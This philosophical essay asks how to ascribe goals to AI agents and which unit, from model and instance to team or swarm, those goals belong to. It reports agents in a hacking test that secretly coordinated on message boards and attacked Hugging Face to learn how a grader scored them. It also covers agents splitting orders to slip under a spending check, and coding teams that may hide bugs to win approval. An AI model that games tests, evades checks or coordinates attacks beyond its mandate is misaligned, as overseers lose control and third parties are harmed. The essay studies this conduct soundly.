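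This is a good reason to ascribe some goal to the agent, but that goal might not be to have a party. An agent that wanted to behave like the character in its description would have held the same conversations. We can't easily separate these goals by rewriting the description to say that the character no longer likes parties. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the agent's desire is a sentence stored in its memory, so deleting that sentence would both remove the desire for a party and change the character. There may be no fact about which of the two goals the agent has.

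Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reach interpretivism in a different way. They first defend the idea that language models only transmit what people have written, as a library does. They then argue that this idea is hard to reconcile with cases in which a model refers to something new. Crediting the model with attitudes, as an interpretivist might, would help explain such cases, but it wouldn't by itself settle which attitudes the model has.

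Other researchers have measured how hard models try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly off. Suppose choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 cm, the model's accuracy in a separate measuring task shows that it could reach 16.2 cm, and its towers average 15.9 cm. Its score is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

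Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and even the two best seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't bring them up to what its abilities allowed.

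The method is useful because it separates a failure to try from a lack of ability. But a score of 0.75 could come from half-hearted work on the tower or from a sensible compromise between the tower and another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, and the study measured only the goal in the prompt. An engineer could calculate the same score for a coding team by testing it on each part of a job separately, but she would face the same ambiguity.

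Researchers also disagree about whether models have stable preferences. A welfare assessment of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), reported consistent preferences across several kinds of experiment. The models avoided tasks that could contribute to real harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations. The main reason for doubt is that a model's behaviour can change with the wording of its prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the models they tested ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across tasks.

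Both sides could be partly right. A model might refuse to help with a poisoning however anyone asks, yet prefer writing poems to essays only when the question mentions poems first. If its choice changes with every rewording, an interpretivist should say there is no fact about which it prefers. People are somewhat like this too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions affected how people assessed their own values.

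Even a stable preference in a model might not carry over to a team. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both what a model represents internally and how it is disposed to act. A team's dispositions depend on its prompts and connections as well as its model, so an engineer would have to test them separately from the model's.

### How much can stay open?

Interventions like the owner's are the best way to choose between rival goals, as long as we assume the team is mostly rational. They can help even after a team has finished its work, if the company saved the team's files. But no experiment can distinguish between goals that would lead to the same behaviour in every situation.

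Interpreters can also prefer goals that they can state in natural terms. The coding team's record up to the end of June fits the goal of fixing bugs, but it also fits the goal of fixing bugs until the end of June and hiding them afterwards. Brouwer and colleagues count it against an interpretation if it uses such artificial concepts. This is sensible, because without some rule of this kind we could never predict anything from past behaviour. But it doesn't help us choose between fixing bugs and making tests pass, since both are natural goals. It could also mislead us about AI systems, whose training may have given them concepts that seem artificial to us.

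When interpretations remain tied, Brouwer and colleagues accept that an agent's attitudes are indeterminate on the points where the interpretations disagree. They find some indeterminacy plausible, since not everything we believe or want is precise. If a theory implied far more than seems plausible, they would look for more evidence or better criteria. For example, it would be odd if there were no fact about whether Ford wanted to make money, but there may well be no fact about whether it wants profit for its own sake or for its shareholders, if it would act the same way for either reason.

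The same attitude works for much of what the coding team does. The team may have a definite goal that customers pay the right total, but no preference between correcting the code and correcting the price list. The owner doesn't need to know more than that. But before she stops reading the team's work, she needs to know whether it wants to fix bugs or to get her approval. She has checked every repair so far, and the two goals would lead to different behaviour only in the jobs she doesn't check.

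## Which unit to interpret: model, instance, team or swarm

The owner of the online shop wants to know whether her coding team is trying to fix bugs or to please her. But the programmer, tester and reviewer may all be instances of one model, and the goal may not belong to the team. Replacing the programmer will help if it alone seeks her approval, but not if every instance of the model does, or if the goal comes from how the three agents divide the work. She therefore has to choose a unit of interpretation, the thing she ascribes beliefs and goals to.

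### The candidates

| Unit | What makes it one thing | When we have a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The numbers that training produced, and the program that uses them | After further training |
| Hardware | The particular chips that run the model | When the work moves to other chips |
| Instance | One model running with one context, on whatever hardware | When a new conversation starts or another model takes over |
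| Thread | A series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | When a new conversation starts |
| Character | A stable manner and set of values that a model plays | When the manner and values change |
| Ensemble | The members and the rule that combines their outputs | When the rule changes |
| Orchestrated team | The roles, and the lead agent or program that assigns them | When someone reorganises it for other work |
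| Agent swarm | The agents' means of contact and shared habits of working | When the agents lose contact or split up |
| Humans and AI together | An activity that needs both | When either side drops out |

Engineers mostly count agents by how the software is organized. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as persisting when a company swaps its model, because its tools, memory and policies stay the same. *Quine* (2026) presents a software design in which each agent is a separate process with its own number. When one agent starts another, both run the same program, but their states diverge from then on. These are good ways to keep track of software, but they don't show which unit has the goals, because an agent that keeps its number and tools may still behave quite differently with a new model.

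### What we talk to when we talk to a chatbot

The best-known discussion of these units, the philosopher David Chalmers's 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is about single conversations. Hundreds of people have written to him about an AI they have come to know over weeks of conversation. They often name it, and he uses "Aura" as an example.

Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, and he leaves open whether Aura really has beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes him admitting that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. An interpretivist can drop the "quasi" and use Chalmers's account of what has quasi-beliefs as an account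 of what has beliefs.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) explains that Chalmers is looking for an interlocutor that processes what we type, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. He rejects the model because it is abstract, doesn't change as the conversation goes on, and varies too much in its behaviour between contexts. He rejects the hardware because a data centre in New York may produce one answer and a data centre in Texas the next, while the same chips serve many other users. An instance fits better, but companies sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, and the interlocutor, Aura, seems to survive the switch. Chalmers therefore chooses the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before.

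Something scattered across many machines could be a single thing. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which also runs on machines around the world but is still one cart that we can put a book in.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the thread is an illusion. He imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor gets a full transcript of the earlier visits and claims that this makes them all the same doctor, which is absurd. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of one model are like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories and habits, not like two different doctors. They acknowledge that this reply doesn't cover a switch to a different model.

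Beckmann and Butlin point out that the steps of a conversation are linked by intermediate results that the model stores as it reads, as well as by the transcript. The model uses these results to generate later words. In one openly available model, predicting one word fragment after a hundred others draws on 64,000 such links. A different model can't use the stored results and has to read the text again from the start, so Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread as the unit to interpret.

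An interpretivist can treat those links as evidence, but should choose between the instance and the thread by which gives better predictions. Suppose a user tells a cooking assistant that her son is allergic to nuts, and the company then switches models. We can expect the new model to leave out nuts because it has read the conversation. But if the old model also tended to push expensive ingredients, we have no reason to expect the new one to do the same. The thread is therefore the better unit for predicting what the assistant will take to be true about the family, and the instance is better for predicting its habits.

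Congdon makes the units smaller still. He expects that one could in principle switch between two models at every word and the result would still make sense. He proposes that if threads exist, they exist at the level of the single word fragment. But a unit that small does too little for us to predict it by ascribing beliefs and goals. Beckmann and Butlin describe a better rule from Goldstein and Lederman, who look for units that we can predict by ascribing fairly simple and coherent attitudes, without dividing the system too finely.

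Congdon's other objection is more serious. A user can tell a model to play a villain, and its apparent values reverse at once although the thread continues. This is a reason to consider characters. Suppose a company sells two tutors that run on one model, strict Ada and easy-going Max. To predict whether a tutor will accept late homework, it helps more to know that it is Ada than which model it runs on. Beckmann and Butlin take characters seriously partly because researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to them. For example, training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it play a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations.

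### People, sensors and software

Brouwer and colleagues argue that a group's attitudes can depend on parts that have no beliefs, such as a rain sensor, as well as on its members' attitudes. Suppose two taxi firms have staff with exactly the same thoughts. At one firm, a roof sensor detects rain and a program calls in extra drivers. The other firm's sensor is broken. Before anyone at either firm has looked outside, the first firm acts as though it is raining and the second doesn't, a difference that an interpreter would miss by asking only the staff.

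A list of an AI team's members may leave out things that help determine what the team believes and does, such as a shared file, an approval rule or an engineer who reads the log every week.

Keeling and Street extend the idea to a single chat. They think the user and the model create the character together, as two players of Dungeons & Dragons create a queen and her bard, and that its mind is spread over the user's brain and the computers. They also argue that characters are real patterns in Dennett's sense, because ascribing attitudes to them makes a conversation much easier to predict. We can accept that characters are real patterns without accepting that their minds extend into the user's brain. If the character kept its opinions and projects when a stranger took over the keyboard, we would have little reason to count the first user as part of it. If it changed completely, the first user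 might have been producing much of the character.

### Drawing the boundary

Perhaps nothing but our own choice makes one unit the right one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can only say whether a system is an agent relative to a frame of reference. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. For each condition, they say, an observer has to make an arbitrary choice:

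- **Boundary.** A person feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables we put in our causal model.
- **Goal.** We need some principle for ruling out meaningless goals, such as a stone's goal of rolling downhill.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs counts as adaptive on one standard and not on another.

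Where we draw the boundary can change which goal we ascribe. The equipment team, for example, splits orders to stay under the $500 limit. If we draw the boundary around the agents, they are avoiding a check, but if we include the software, the system both blocks large orders and gets around its own block. The first description is simpler and leads us to expect further attempts to avoid the check.

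This suggests that "arbitrary" is too strong. As with Dennett's stances, we can choose a frame, but we can't choose whether its predictions succeed. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as one principle for selecting frames, but leave open which principles are defensible. The choice also depends on the question. A manager who wants to know whether the whole purchasing system will overspend has good reason to include the software.

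Enactivists, who base agency on the organisation of living things, object to letting an observer draw an agent's boundary. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that they think an agent has to set its own boundary, as a living cell does by maintaining its membrane. On this view, current language models aren't agents. Better predictions wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is with interpretivism itself. Abel and colleagues take their four conditions largely from enactivists, who would reject the conclusion.

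### When the members are copies

A collection of copies can look like an agent even when the copies aren't working together. Suppose a thousand people are going to a conference, and each asks an assistant to book a room. All the assistants are instances of one model, which chooses the Crown Hotel 70% of the time. The Crown has 80 rooms and receives about 700 requests. The hotel across the road gets hardly any, and its manager might suspect a boycott. But anyone who had tried the model twenty times could have predicted the rush, and if the assistants had been working together for the travellers, they would have spread the bookings around the town.

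Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence of a group agent. When people in different offices all do the same surprising thing, we suspect that they have talked. When instances of one model do it, we should first suspect that the model would do it anywhere. Two changes would help to show whether the unity comes from similarity or from organisation:

| Change | If the agents are merely similar | If they are organised |
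|---|---|---|
| Cut the links between them | They go on doing the same thing | The pattern breaks up |
| Give half of them a different model and keep the links | The new half behaves differently | The new half fits in with the rest |

The second change is less reliable, because models from different companies may have similar habits. It also helps to look for division of labour. Copies of a model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, so if one searches while another checks and a third waits, the difference needs an explanation, though it may only be that an engineer gave them different prompts.

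Being alike can also help agents to organise, as it may have done in the largest case on record.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own task and was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It draws on the messages and on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

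The agents' apparent aim was to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed a grader would read the records of their work and reject those answers. OpenAI used no such grader, and they could have passed by handing the answers in. The false belief explains why they kept working. They hoped Hugging Face held clues about how the scoring worked. METR analysed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and that this was the main motive of about 60. An AI model classified the agents' motives, and METR didn't check its classifications in detail.

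We could say that the agent behind the attack was the model, each instance, a few coordinators or the whole collection. These readings lead us to expect different things:

| If the agent was | We should expect |
|---|---|
| The model | Instances with no contact with these agents to pursue the same end |
| Each instance | Agents to differ, and to help only when their own aims gave them a reason |
| A group of coordinators | The work to stop or change direction when the coordinators did |
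| The whole | The work to continue towards the same end as members came and went |

Some evidence favors interpreting the model. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one research model, and OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Agents also understood very cryptic messages at once, which METR suggests may be because they were similar models doing similar tasks. But we can't tell from the model's tendencies which of the tens of thousands of agents would take part, and the other 5% of the attackers ran on a different model. The model seems more like a temperament that most of the agents shared than something that wanted to get into Hugging Face.

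The case for interpreting the instances is better. Each agent reasoned about its own task, and some acted differently from the rest of the group. One refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Another had thought of an experiment that could reveal how the scoring worked but might ruin its own result. Minutes before finishing, it concluded that the risk to itself was too great and cancelled its attempt. We couldn't predict either decision from what the group was trying to do.

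Other agents did ruin their own chances for the group's sake. One with a very large budget left hesitated, but went ahead after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". A defender of the instance reading can repeat the target challenge and say that such agents simply wanted to help their peers, a motive METR's analysis found in 21 of the 100.

It is unclear how much the attack depended on the coordinators, even though they look like leaders. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that these made up about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But it wasn't a main coordinator of the attack, and only 25 of the 100 joiners showed signs of acting on an assignment or a division of labour. Early on 12 July, the eleven agents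 that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators all stopped running, and the attack died down. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, though, probably because something outside shut them down, so the loss of the coordinators may not explain the decline. To separate the effect of losing coordinators from the effect of losing agents in general, someone would have to stop eleven coordinators in one run and eleven other agents in another.

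Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues for interpreting the whole collective, which he calls the Board. The Board outlasted individual members. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a successor with more time left, and projects passed from one owner to the next. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped answering. A teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. The agents also pooled evidence. When their machines kept restarting, they blamed a shortage of memory until enough of them had reported restarts when memory wasn't short. When an agent found a promising way into Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other projects to pursue it.

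The Board was still a loose unit, with agents coming and going freely and no settled way to make decisions. Anyone could object to a plan, but one agent allowed only about forty seconds for objections before going ahead. Others ignored requests to wait and overwrote one another's work. Grinbaum concludes that the Board was more than a statistical aggregate but less than a corporate agent. In Rovane's terms, it had parts of a rational point of view. It could correct its theory about the restarts, but it had no reliable way to make its members act on a common decision.

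The evidence supports treating the whole as a simple agent that spent a few days trying to get past the grader, though the instances also had their own goals. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has measured how much this view improves predictions, and METR warns that the AI models that did most of its reading may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Two forecasters could test the improvement by spending the same number of hours reading the records up to the evening of 10 July, one to interpret the Board and the other to interpret as many members as possible. Each would then predict what most agents would be doing the next afternoon and which abandoned projects would get new owners.

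### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The goal of a larger group of agents was easier to identify. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they found a solution in 88 hours. These agents were given one problem from the start, whereas the agents on the message board had separate tasks and came to share an aim that nobody had given them. We can predict from the assignment that the mathematical agents will work on the problem, so their common purpose is no evidence that the group had a goal of its own.

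The success of 10,000 AI agents in finding a proof doesn't by itself show that they form a group agent. Suppose that each agent had worked alone, with a one in 5,000 chance of finding the proof. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%. Such a collection would be an aggregate, like a pile of lottery tickets. It would be closer to Oppenheimer's scientists if the agents used one another's partial results and gave up approaches that others had shown to be hopeless.

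An engineer could test whether the agents work alone or as an organised group by inserting a mistake into one widely useful partial result. If they work alone, the mistake would affect only one line of work. If they are organised, it would spread at first, and the engineer could then see whether the group traced it, withdrew it and repaired the work that depended on it.

### More than one agent at once

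We don't have to choose one unit. Ford can want profit while its accountant wants a quiet life, and each goal helps us predict something different. Beckmann and Butlin cite a proposal that we should count language models at different levels in different contexts. The message board case supports this. To predict whether one agent would refuse to join the attack, we should interpret that instance. To predict whether another agent would take over a dead agent's project, interpreting the whole group might work better. To predict whether such an episode could happen again next month, we should study the model, even if the model has no goals.

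The view that there are several units to interpret is especially plausible when their goals conflict. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably mean losing its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word. In its reasoning, the first agent weighed its reluctance to throw away its remaining budget against the value of the result to everyone else, and it apparently went ahead. An observer would have had to know about both the group's needs and the agent's own task to expect it to agree and then delay.

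Rovane might say that this instance contained parts of two points of view. It seems simpler to call it one agent with two loyalties, like an employee who stays late but complains about it. Either way, we should count its conduct only once. If a worker in an AI team deletes a file, that single deletion may be both the worker's act and the team's.

We should limit how many units we accept, because hardly any of the possible subgroups of the 1,200 agents on the message board would help us predict anything. Two groups with the same members can both qualify, as the two philosophy committees did, but each needs some work or role of its own.

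### How to choose

An interpreter who has to choose a unit can proceed as follows:

1. Decide what to predict, and over what period.
2. List the units that might matter and say what belongs to each, including any people, files and rules that affect what it does.
3. Start with the smallest unit that could explain the behaviour, usually a single instance.
4. If several instances behave alike, test one of them alone. If it does the same thing, the explanation is probably the model or a shared prompt.
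5. Change one thing at a time, such as a member, the model, the coordinator or the links between the agents, and see which change alters the end that the agents pursue.
6. Ascribe goals to a larger unit only if that brings a predictive gain, and keep the smaller units for the questions they answer better.

The shop's owner wants to know whether the team will leave faults unrepaired in the parts of the software that she never checks. She plants some there, and the team ignores them. She then gives the programmer the same job on its own, and it repairs every one. Neither the programmer nor its model seems to be the problem. When she reassembles the team, the programmer reports the faults, but the reviewer sends back any repair that nobody has asked for, and after two rejections the programmer stops reporting them. She replaces the programmer with an instance of another model, which also stops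 within a day. When she changes the reviewer's instructions so that it accepts such repairs, the team starts fixing the faults. She can now explain the neglect by the reviewer's rule and what the programmer learned from it, without supposing that the team wanted her approval.
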